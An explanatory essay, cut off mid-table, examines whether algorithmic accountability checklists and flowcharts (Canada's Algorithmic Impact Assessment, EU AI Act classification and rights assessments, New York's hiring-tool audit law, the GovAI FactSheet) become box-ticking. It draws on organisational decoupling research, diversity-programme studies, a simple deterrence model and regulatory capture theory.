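# Do accountability checklists and flowcharts for algorithmic systems become box-ticking? Evidence from AI and other regulated fields

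## What are these checklists and flowcharts, and what counts as box-ticking?

Accountability checklists and flowcharts are forms that an organisation completes before or while it uses an algorithmic system, which is software that makes or helps to make decisions about people, such as who gets a visa, a benefit, a loan or a job interview. A checklist is a fixed list of questions or steps that someone must complete and usually sign. A flowchart is a branching set of questions used to decide whether a rule applies and how strict the duties are. A scored questionnaire that puts a project into a tier is also a flowchart, since the answers determine the duties. Public bodies in Canada, the European Union and the United States have adopted such forms since 2019. The standing complaint is that organisations treat them as box-ticking, which means filling them in and carrying on as before.

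### What a form is for

A form can serve four different purposes, and it is hard to argue sensibly about whether forms work without saying which purpose is meant.

Checklists and flowcharts can serve four purposes. Some remind the person doing the work what to check. A pilot's pre-flight list has succeeded if the pilot notices the wrong flap setting, even if nobody looks at the paper again. Others are used to decide whether a rule applies or which tier of duties a project falls into, and the danger is that the person answering knows which tier would be less demanding. A form can also block a project until somebody has met a condition, but this works only if someone is willing to enforce it. Finally, a form can leave a record for an inspector, a buyer, a journalist or a court, which is of little use if none of them reads it.

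Most forms do several of these jobs at once, and the jobs can conflict. An engineer who writes down every doubt about a system makes the form a better reminder, but also creates evidence for anyone who later sues. If the form is going to be published, the engineer will probably describe those doubts more vaguely.

### The algorithmic instruments

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the oldest of the schemes described here. Federal departments must complete it under a directive of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for the civil service. The directive took effect in April 2019, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. An early version of the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions and took 35 minutes. The current version, described in the Government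 of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers are scored to give the system one of four impact levels, which determines duties such as the type of peer review and how large a part humans must play in the decisions. The questionnaire therefore mainly sorts systems by impact, but it is also a modest gate, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and release the assessment before a system goes into production. Releasing it also creates a public record.

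The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies and public bodies across the member states, contains two more instruments. One is a flowchart for deciding whether a system is "high-risk", the category that carries most of the Act's duties. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU product law, or its use may appear on a list in Annex III, which covers fields such as hiring, credit and policing. A provider (the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name) can exempt a system on the list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares the ground for a human's assessment. Systems that profile people can never be exempted this way.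 A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning, register the system, and hand the reasoning over if a national authority asks. This is self-classification, meaning that the regulated organisation decides for itself whether the rule applies to it.

The Act's other instrument is the fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study, made before first use, of the harm a high-risk system may do to people's rights. The duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system, and only on some of them: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Article 27, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lists what they must describe:

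- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. The article doesn't require the deployer to wait for the authority's approval, so the assessment serves as a reminder and a record but does little to prevent deployment. The AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, is responsible for developing the questionnaire template. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already set out elements for a model template.

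Neither European duty binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product law. The impact assessment applies to Annex III uses, so it will be required from the 2027 date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. The 2026 regulation also lets deployers copy relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment into the new one, which saves duplicate work but makes it easier to complete the document without thinking about the system afresh. Guidance on the flowchart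 has been delayed too. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May.

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower. Employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and race group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that they use such a tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker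 Protection, states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but an employer can meet Local Law 144's audit requirement whatever the audit finds, so any pressure the law itself creates to fix a biased tool has to come from making the results public.

The AI FactSheet, formally the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, was created by the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that buy AI systems. Vendors use the form to describe a system's purpose, intended domain, training data and other details. The Coalition compares it to the "nutrition facts" on a food packet. In 2023, privacy staff in San José, California, found that vendors were reluctant to explain how their products used data, and that other agencies had the same problem, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met that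 November and formed the Coalition, which published its first templates in March 2024. By then it had more than 150 member agencies, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) co-written by someone who worked for San José. No statute requires agencies to use the FactSheet, so it can block a purchase only where an agency refuses to buy without one.

### A definition that evidence could contradict

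"Box-ticking" is usually an insult, which makes it hard to test for. A more usable definition is completing a required procedure in a way that has no effect on the decision or the system. The opposite is substantive compliance, which means doing the work the procedure is meant to bring about.

Under this definition, what matters is what would have happened without the form, not the attitude of the person who filled it in. A conscientious team can spend three weeks on an impact assessment and change nothing. A form has more effect when a bored manager skims it, discovers that the project needs outside review, and drops the project, even if the manager never finishes the form.

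An organisation whose system was sound from the start will also change nothing, which is no fault of the organisation or the form. A single unchanged project is therefore weak evidence of box-ticking, and a procedure should be judged by whether it changes anything across many projects, including some that needed changing. When a form is written for outsiders, the relevant decision is the reader's. A FactSheet that changes nothing at the vendor has still had an effect if a city reads it and buys a different product.

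Good evidence that an assessment was more than box-ticking would include changes to the system between the first and last drafts, abandoned projects, or contracts that a buyer rewrote after reading the answers. A form dated after the purchase would suggest box-ticking. Canada's scheme comes close to producing the right data, since departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. But they are only required to publish the final version, so the public cannot see from it what, if anything, the assessment changed.

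### Three gaps that a completion rate hides

The number of forms completed, which officials tend to cite to show that a procedure works, is weak evidence that it does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a city runs 100 systems that affect residents. Staff decide that 20 of them fall under the rule and complete all 20 forms, a completion rate of 100%. Some of the other 80 systems are as risky as any of those 20. In 12 of the forms, the city promises that a caseworker will review every decision, but the caseworkers click "approve" after four seconds. For the remaining eight systems, caseworkers do review decisions carefully, but the errors come from a faulty database that they never see, and just as many residents wrongly lose benefits as before.

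The city has three separate problems. Some systems never enter the procedure (a coverage gap), some forms do not match what people do (a practice gap), and some of the promised work is done but makes no difference to residents (an outcome gap). The completion rate is still 100%, because it measures only whether forms were completed, and only for systems that someone had already decided to count.

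To find a coverage gap, a researcher needs to compare the forms with a list of systems from another source, such as purchase contracts, software licences or a staff survey. Some systems may be missing because the rules exempt them. Canada's directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes many exemptions. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, pure research, systems that apply plain legal criteria without replacing anyone's judgment, or systems from before April 2020 that have not been significantly modified since. In Europe, most high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules begin to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Researchers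 therefore have to separate the systems that lawmakers deliberately left out from those that an organisation misjudged or hid. The distinction may not matter much to the people affected, because a tax system can harm them as much as an immigration system.

Finding a practice gap requires looking at the work itself, for example by watching staff, pulling the system's logs, interviewing the people named as reviewers on the form, or running a backcheck, which is an independent repeat measurement to test whether an auditor's report was true. Canadian departments must be ready to supply documentary evidence for their answers on request. This helps, but it is a weaker check because the documents can match the form even when caseworkers do something different.

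The outcome gap is the hardest to measure. Researchers have to count something that matters to people, such as wrongful refusals or successful appeals, and compare places that use the procedure with similar places that don't. The best design assigns the procedure at random. The next best introduces it in some offices earlier than in others. A before-and-after comparison is the weakest because so much else changes over time. Canada's 2020 cut-off allows a rough comparison between older and newer systems, but the two groups differ in technology as well as paperwork.

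These gaps need different fixes. Box-ticking in the strict sense is mostly a practice gap. A coverage gap needs a wider rule or better detection. An outcome gap can persist even when everyone complies sincerely, if the form has the wrong questions on it. Tougher enforcement would then only produce more useless work.

### Borrowing evidence from older fields

Very little of this measurement exists for algorithmic systems. The European high-risk duties have not started, so they have no track record. New York's law has been enforced for about three and a half years, and the FactSheet has been in use for less than three. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), who interviewed vendors and public officials about the FactSheet, found limited empirical evidence on how people produce, interpret or use such documents. That makes it even harder to determine how the documents affect the people subject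 to the systems.

Other fields have had mandatory forms for much longer. Surgeons run through checklists, scientific journals impose reporting checklists on authors, developers write environmental impact assessments, factories hire auditors, and engineers write safety arguments for dangerous machinery. Some of these fields have randomised trials and decades of records. But a result from an operating theatre may not apply to a hiring tool, so we check each borrowed result against three questions before relying on it.

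It is easier to tell whether a checklist works in surgery than in algorithmic hiring. Hospitals count deaths and infections, so their records will eventually show if a surgical checklist has no effect. A person whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job usually never finds out, and no register records the error.

People who fill in these forms don't always benefit from doing it well. A surgical team does, because the checklist serves its existing aim of keeping the patient alive. But an employer that commissions a thorough bias audit may end up publishing evidence against itself.

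Checklists differ in how easily an outsider can check the answers. An observer in an operating theatre can see whether the team pauses to confirm the patient's name, but checking a vendor's statement about training data requires access that the vendor controls.

The answers will differ between algorithmic instruments, and sometimes within one. A Canadian department has some reason to answer carefully, because finding a flaw before launch may spare it years of appeals. But it also has a reason to give answers that keep its impact level low, since a higher level brings extra duties. In New York's bias audits, the employer gains little from a thorough report and holds most of the data, so studies of factories that pay their own inspectors are likely to be a better guide than evidence from surgery.

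## How can a procedure be followed and still lose its purpose?

A procedure can become box-ticking without anyone lying. Since the 1970s, sociologists and legal scholars have tried to explain how this happens, mostly by studying schools, hospitals and employers. They disagree about the cause, which matters because a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

### Structures that exist to be seen

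The best-known explanation is Meyer and Rowan's (1977) proposal, in *Institutionalized Organizations*, that many departments, policies and procedures exist because outsiders expect them. Most theorists at the time assumed that organisations have them because they help to coordinate work. A safety department, for example, makes a company look responsible to insurers, courts and its own workers, while a company without one looks negligent even if it has fewer accidents. Adopting the expected structure therefore brings trust and money whether or not the structure does anything.

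General rules fit particular cases badly, and different outsiders expect incompatible things of an organisation. If managers enforced every rule, they would disrupt the work, and if they inspected it closely, they would create a record of how often practice departs from policy. So they leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan used the term "decoupling" for the resulting gap between an organisation's formal structure and what its people do each day.

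They thought the gap could last for years even if very few people were cynical, because everyone involved assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith. Accreditors and government agencies go along with this assumption too, since a close inspection amounts to an accusation.

The theory predicts the widest gaps where outsiders find it hardest to judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars with high-school graduates. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court can condemn it, but a graduate is harder to discredit. An automated hiring tool looks more like the graduate, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. Meyer and Rowan's article contained no data, however, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse in the long run.

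By 2012, organisations faced far more demands for transparency, and a gap between policy and practice had become harder to keep up. Bromley and Powell (2012) reviewed the research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They argued that organisations increasingly do what their policies require without anyone knowing whether the required activity achieves its aim, and that scholars were looking for the wrong thing. They called this problem means–ends decoupling. It corresponds to the outcome gap in the invented city described earlier, while the older policy–practice decoupling corresponds to the practice gap.

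Means–ends decoupling has different signs. An inspector who checks only whether staff followed the policy will find nothing wrong. Because the organisation is sincere, it responds to poor results by adding monitoring. Bromley and Powell expected internal structures to grow more complex, reforms to continue without end, and money to be diverted from the organisation's main work.

### Inspecting the paperwork

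The way inspectors work can widen the gap between an organisation's records and its work, which inspection is meant to close. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described how in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor can't watch every operation or re-examine every decision, so the auditor checks the organisation's own control system: whether a policy exists, whether somebody signed each step, whether the records are complete. The organisation learns what the auditor looks at and invests in that. Its records improve, but the work they describe may not. Power also saw a worse possibility, that staff would drop useful tasks that leave no record in favour of tasks that do.

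A financial auditor who checks a company's controls and finds a sound approval process can reasonably test fewer invoices, but still has to test some. For many algorithmic systems, there is no agreement on what an auditor should test in place of invoices.

*Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, reports similar behaviour in nursing homes in the United States, England and Australia. It calls this ritualism, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for sticking to the approved means while losing sight of the goal. Suppose an inspector faults a home for incomplete care plans, and the home moves a nurse from the ward to the office to complete them. The home passes the next inspection, but residents see less of the nurse. If the regulator responds to each scandal with another specific rule, it produces more ritualism. The book favours a smaller number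 of broad standards about residents' lives, which inspectors judge by talking to residents and staff as well as by reading files.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, put more weight on self-interest. In environmental, securities, employment, health care and several other areas of American law, an organisation can reduce or escape liability for employees' misconduct by showing that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. Lawmakers presumably expected such programmes to prevent misconduct, but Krawiec found little evidence that they did and growing evidence that they didn't. Courts have trouble telling an effective programme from a decorative one, so a firm can adopt the decorative one and get the same legal protection. This suggests that firms will produce the most paperwork where it gives them the most protection. It also makes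 a hollow programme worse than none, because the firm has less to fear from misconduct.

### How employers' policies became evidence of fairness

American employment law is the best-documented case of courts giving that protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but employers could not be sure how to comply in practice. They created their own grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, which personnel staff and lawyers came to treat as signs of a fair workplace. Employers then presented these measures in court as evidence, and judges began to accept them.

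The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which regulated organisations end up supplying the content of the law that is supposed to regulate them. Unlike regulatory capture, in which an industry acts to steer the rules, it does not require lobbying. Edelman set out the full theory in *Working Law* (2016). *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises her argument that employers' practices appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it, and leave managers as free to decide as before.

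In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the part of the theory that concerns judges. In a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, they recorded when judges inferred fair treatment from the presence of a structure. A judge defers to a grievance procedure, for example, by noting that it exists without asking whether workers ever win under it. Deference rose over the period. It was most likely when the worker suing had little power, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something about the employer that they couldn't observe.

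Both patterns are a problem for anyone hoping to use similar documents for algorithms. People whom a system turns down for a job or a benefit rarely have much power, and the system's inner workings are about as hard to observe as an employer's intentions.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* and found that employers fared much better when judges relied on such structures without scrutiny. It is hard to know how much of that advantage came from the judges' deference, since a judge who already thinks the worker's case is weak may cite the grievance procedure simply for convenience. The sample also consists of written opinions, so it leaves out disputes that were settled, and it stops in 1999.

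The argument has a bigger gap, because grievance procedures and diversity programmes may make workplaces fairer. If they do, a judge can reasonably treat them as evidence of fairness. Showing that they are merely symbolic requires measuring their effects.

### Which diversity measures changed who became a manager

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, measured the effects of seven common diversity programmes. They studied 708 private workplaces in the United States between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace. Employers' annual reports to the federal government supplied the race and sex of managers, and interviews with personnel staff supplied the dates when workplaces adopted or dropped each programme. The analysis compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between employers, such as how much they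 care about diversity. It also controlled for national trends, local labour markets, lawsuits, firm size and many other factors.

The table gives the change in the odds that a manager came from each group, averaged over the years a programme ran. Odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. A dash marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
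|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity in managers' evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

The programmes at the top of the table made a person or team responsible for results, and they produced gains with no significant losses for any of these groups. Training and evaluations, which aim to correct individual managers' biases, had almost no effect overall and were sometimes followed by a decline. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces ran diversity training and only 19% had a committee, which needs no extra staff or consultants.

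Even the good results were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to an estimated 1.8%.

Training is a good example of means–ends decoupling. Employers provided real training. Of the workplaces that trained managers, 70% made attendance compulsory, and 98% of the programmes used live instructors. An auditor checking whether the training took place would have passed most of these employers.

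The affirmative action plan is the closest thing in the study to an algorithmic impact assessment, and its results are evidence against the sceptics' view. Many federal contractors were required each year to analyse their own workforce, set goals and write a timetable. Almost no employer met its goals, according to earlier research by Jonathan Leonard that Kalev and colleagues cite, yet the plans preceded gains for white women and black men. One likely reason is that the rules also required the employer to put a named official in charge, with authority, resources and access to top management. The effect was smaller than that of a committee, and one of the study's statistical checks weakened the result for white managers.

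Winning a government contract, which brought a firm under the affirmative action rules, did not by itself increase diversity among managers. But a federal compliance review raised the odds of being a manager by about 8% for both white women and black men, and discrimination lawsuits preceded gains for white women, black women and black men. After training began, the odds fell by roughly 9% for white women and 11% for black women at employers without contracts, but rose for white women and black men at contractors. Kalev and colleagues suggest this is because contractors usually had somebody responsible for compliance. When they tested such structures directly, they found that each of the weaker programmes worked better for at least one group where the structures were in place.

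The study was not randomised, so something other than the programmes could explain its results. For example, an employer might have set up a committee in the same year that a new chief executive decided to promote more women. The results held when Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of such events two and three years before adoption, and when they repeated the analysis using only employers that eventually adopted each programme. The federal data group together everyone above first-line supervisor, so they can't show whether anyone became an executive, and a count of managers is only a rough measure of discrimination. The study is still much stronger than anything available for algorithmic forms, and it rules out the claim that all compliance structures are for show. But judges were wrong to treat every such structure as equally good evidence.

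### From employment to privacy and algorithms

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws ask companies for policies, records, assessments and responsible officers. Companies hand this work to compliance professionals, who buy software from outside vendors to do it. Waldman argued that this process turns the law's vague duty to protect people into a set of fields in a program, that engineers see only the fields, and that a complete file ends up being treated as privacy itself.

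Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which drew on interviews with corporate privacy officers in several countries. They found that officers in the United States and Germany had real influence over business decisions, which they attributed to broad legal duties combined with active regulators. But those officers had an interest in describing themselves as influential. Waldman's evidence is also limited. Research on professionals and vendors can show that people treat the law as a list of documents, but it can't show how much privacy is lost as a result, or whether companies would have done better without the documents. Privacy scholars have no study comparable to the one that followed 708 workplaces over decades.

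In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) expect the same drift wherever the assessment of an algorithm involves only a developer and a regulator. The developer writes most of the documentation, so it chooses which features and consequences to record. It also has a reason not to investigate too hard, because the law can hold a company liable for failing to act on dangers it knew about. With no one else involved, the regulator gradually adopts the developer's idea of a good assessment. Metcalf and colleagues propose giving the public access to the documents and the right to challenge them in court.

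That remedy fits poorly with Edelman's results because it relies on courts. Metcalf and colleagues themselves describe judges who refuse to recognise harms from computing as grounds for a lawsuit. A right to sue would help much more if judges had to ask whether an assessment changed anything than if they could just check that it existed.

### When paperwork is the cheaper choice

To put the argument from self-interest in numbers, suppose a firm must assess a hiring tool. It can do a real assessment, which costs c_s, or produce only the paperwork, which costs c_p. A real assessment also brings the firm a benefit b, such as fewer bad hires. If the firm produces only the paperwork, a check will reveal this with probability q, and the firm will then pay a penalty P.

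The real work then costs c_s − b, and the paperwork costs c_p + qP on average. The firm does the real work when

c_s − c_p − b < qP

Suppose, for illustration, that the real work costs $200,000, the paperwork costs $10,000, the penalty is $500,000, and the firm gains nothing from the real work. The left side is then $190,000, so q must exceed 190,000 / 500,000, or 0.38. A regulator would have to expose more than 38% of hollow assessments. The next table shows how this threshold changes with b, and how large the penalty would have to be if checks exposed only 5% of hollow assessments.

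| Firm's own benefit from the real work (b) | q must exceed, if P = $500,000 | P must exceed, if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| −$100,000 | 0.58 | $5.8 million |
| $0 | 0.38 | $3.8 million |
| $100,000 | 0.18 | $1.8 million |
| $150,000 | 0.08 | $800,000 |
| $200,000 | no check needed | no penalty needed |

How much policing a procedure needs depends largely on b. A surgical checklist has a high b and may need little. The top row describes a firm for which the real work is a liability, as a thorough bias audit can be, and even a regulator who catches half of all hollow assessments is too weak to deter that firm from producing them.

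The other quantity to change is q, which is easy to overestimate. It is the chance that anybody checks multiplied by the chance that the check distinguishes real work from paperwork. If inspectors who read documents spot a hollow assessment one time in four, then inspecting every firm gives a q of only 0.25, still short of 0.38. More inspections of the same kind can't raise q enough, so the regulator needs a better test, such as a backcheck.

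A test also has to avoid penalising firms that did the work. If it wrongly penalises them with probability f, the right side of the inequality becomes (q − f)P. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.2, that is $150,000, and the firm goes back to paperwork.

Judicial deference brings q close to zero in a courtroom where the judge infers fairness from the existence of a policy. If a court discovers that a programme was hollow but halves the penalty because the programme existed, the required q doubles to 0.76.

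But the model only fits firms that know they are choosing, and many don't. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice for different reasons. Where units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A team that believes the form is enough isn't comparing $190,000 with anything. A bigger penalty may only make it fill in the form more carefully, whereas an hour with someone who knows what a proper assessment involves might change what it does.

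The model also represents the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, the product team may pay for the assessment while the legal department benefits, so b is large for the company but zero for the people deciding. Another assumption is that the "real work" is effective. Employers who ran live, compulsory diversity training were already doing the real work, and raising q to 1 would have produced more training without making it more effective.

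### Can an empty structure fill up?

Defenders of symbolic compliance reasonably reply that it may not stay symbolic. An employer may appoint an equal-opportunity officer to impress a court, but that officer still has a career to build and wants to show results. Workers who read the new policy may start to complain when managers ignore it. Meyer and Rowan similarly noted that people who commit themselves to a ceremonial structure often use informal means to make things work.

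Kalev and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Edelman and Stephen Petterson in which equal-opportunity departments increased diversity only indirectly, by expanding recruitment programmes aimed at women and minorities. Kalev and colleagues then found gains from full-time diversity staff even after allowing for recruitment, so the staff probably helped in other ways too.

Their data can't show whether hollow structures became more effective over time, because each figure is an average over a programme's whole life. They also didn't record which employers were committed from the start, although they found that early adopters, who might be expected to be the most committed, got no better results than late ones. The officer needs time to gain influence, and needs a credible outside threat to point to. If courts accept the structure as proof of fairness as soon as it exists, that threat disappears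 before the officer has had time to gain influence.

The reply also holds only if the procedure gives someone a continuing job. A committee or an official can push for more next year. When a project manager completes a questionnaire alone on the afternoon before launch, nobody has the job of pushing for more afterward.

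## Who writes the checklists, and how would we know if industry had captured them?

A checklist can also be weak from the day it takes effect because the firms that must complete it helped to write it. Critics call this regulatory capture, often with no evidence beyond industry's involvement. The published evidence does not prove capture of New York's hiring law, the technical standards for the EU's AI Act, or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the strictest test scholars have proposed, though New York's law comes closest.

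### From a theory of regulation to a test for capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A licensing rule, for example, may appear to protect consumers while keeping out competitors. Firms have more influence over a rule because each has a lot at stake, while each consumer has too little to follow the debate over it.

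Stigler also thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, so if a rule enriched established firms, that was its purpose. But nearly every rule enriches somebody, and the economist Roger Noll warned that a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". A law requiring bias audits, for example, creates income for auditors even if no auditor ever spoke to a legislator.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote that warning and set a much higher bar. For them, capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging it has to:

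- say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could overturn
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

Very few alleged cases of capture pass Carpenter and Moss's test. They question the proof even for the textbook example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct American agency that controlled entry to the airline business. They accept that their test will miss real cases. A rule that fails it may be free of capture, or the evidence, such as emails, may not have been found.

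They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped, or if both the rule and the agency were replaced. People who call a checklist "captured" often argue for abolishing it, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

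### How an industry moves a regulator

The familiar way for industry to capture a regulator is through material reward, such as a donation or the prospect of a well-paid job. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and left for a senior post at a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible in that case but unproven.

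Companies can capture a regulator without bribes if they control the information it receives. Officials who know they don't understand a technology ask the people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI those people work largely for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. A company can mislead an agency without lying, by choosing which facts to supply. It can also supply so many facts that only another company has the staff to read them, a tactic the law professor Wendy Wagner called "information capture" in 2010.

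The third route is a shared outlook, which James Kwak called "cultural capture" when writing about the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's collection. Regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially. An official who admires AI engineers' intelligence may accept a weak standard even though nobody has offered anything in return. Such cases are hard to fit to the test, which requires intent. If regulators pick up the industry's outlook just by working alongside it, the rule may end up equally weak without anyone having intended it.

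Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen described advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management. Seven mentioned the companies' status among officials, and seven mentioned their influence on the media. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The counts don't measure how often any of these routes changed a rule.

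### Small changes with large effects

A detailed procedural rule gives an industry many provisions to lobby over. A company that openly opposed bias audits would attract press coverage, but one that asks an agency to adjust a definition probably won't. Yet the definition determines which companies have to complete the form, exemptions excuse some of those companies, and the metric determines what the form can reveal.

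The metric is the hardest of these for an outsider to follow. In an invented example, a hiring tool passes 50% of the men and 25% of the women who apply to one employer. The impact ratio for women is 0.5, which is a large disparity. Now suppose the rule lets that employer combine its 200 male and 200 female applicants with 1,800 of each from the vendor's other customers, where the tool passes 50% of men and 48% of women. The published table would then show a combined ratio of 0.91, which hides the disparity at this employer.

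New York's law allows an employer to pool its data with a vendor's in this way. The city's rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Vendors pay lawyers to notice such details, while most job applicants don't know that anyone is discussing the rules.

### How New York narrowed its hiring law

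*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that the city's 2021 law covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, but only if the process must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Few if any hiring tools fully replace a human, so the law's reach depends on the meaning of "substantially assist". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules, limited the phrase to tools whose output is the main reason for a decision.

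An employer that gives the tool's score 45% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 55% is therefore not covered by the law, even if most applicants are rejected because of a low score. Another employer may give the same tool's score more weight and need an audit. Applicants can't see the weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's reading of the rule.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, studied how the rules came about. They analysed the 46 comments from the department's third and final consultation, in January 2023, and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts over the following year. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three hiring platforms. Labour groups were poorly represented, and only a few comments discussed what the details would mean for applicants.

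Civil society groups frequently asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Vendors also pressed for narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audit, but they didn't get everything they asked for. One platform suggested that an internal team could replace the independent auditor, but the law still requires an independent one.

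Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Interviewees who knew the drafting process also blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

On the test, the public interest in auditing tools that screen people out of jobs is easy to defend, and it was the purpose of the law. The narrow definition clearly moved away from that purpose, but the evidence that industry caused the shift is thinner. The comments show that industry got what it asked for, but the phrase "substantially assist" was already in the statute, and a city department can't delete words from a law. The department did choose how to define the phrase, but it may have kept the definition narrow because it lacked the staff to police a broad one. Some members of the research team had also submitted comments, on the civil society side. The department's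 internal drafts and records of its meetings with vendors could settle the matter. Without them, capture is likely but unproven. It would also be weak capture, unless employers start using the audits as a defense in court.

Nobody has shown that industry was behind the law's other gaps. The audits cover sex, race and combinations of the two, but not disability, age or religion, so they don't help an applicant whom a tool marks down because of a disability. Groves and colleagues don't attribute this omission to lobbying. Convenience may explain it, since the law borrowed its categories from federal employment reporting and many employers already hold the data. The law also binds employers rather than the vendors who build the tools, mainly because few vendors are likely to be based in the city.

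### Who writes the European standards

The AI Act sets requirements for providers of high-risk systems, such as managing risks and using suitable data, but leaves much of the detail to "harmonised standards". Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these at the European Commission's request through a joint committee called JTC 21. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose another route, but following the standards is easiest, so most will use them as their checklist.

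The committee doesn't publish its members' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct them, mainly from LinkedIn. It found 143 people who appeared to be involved:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
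| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

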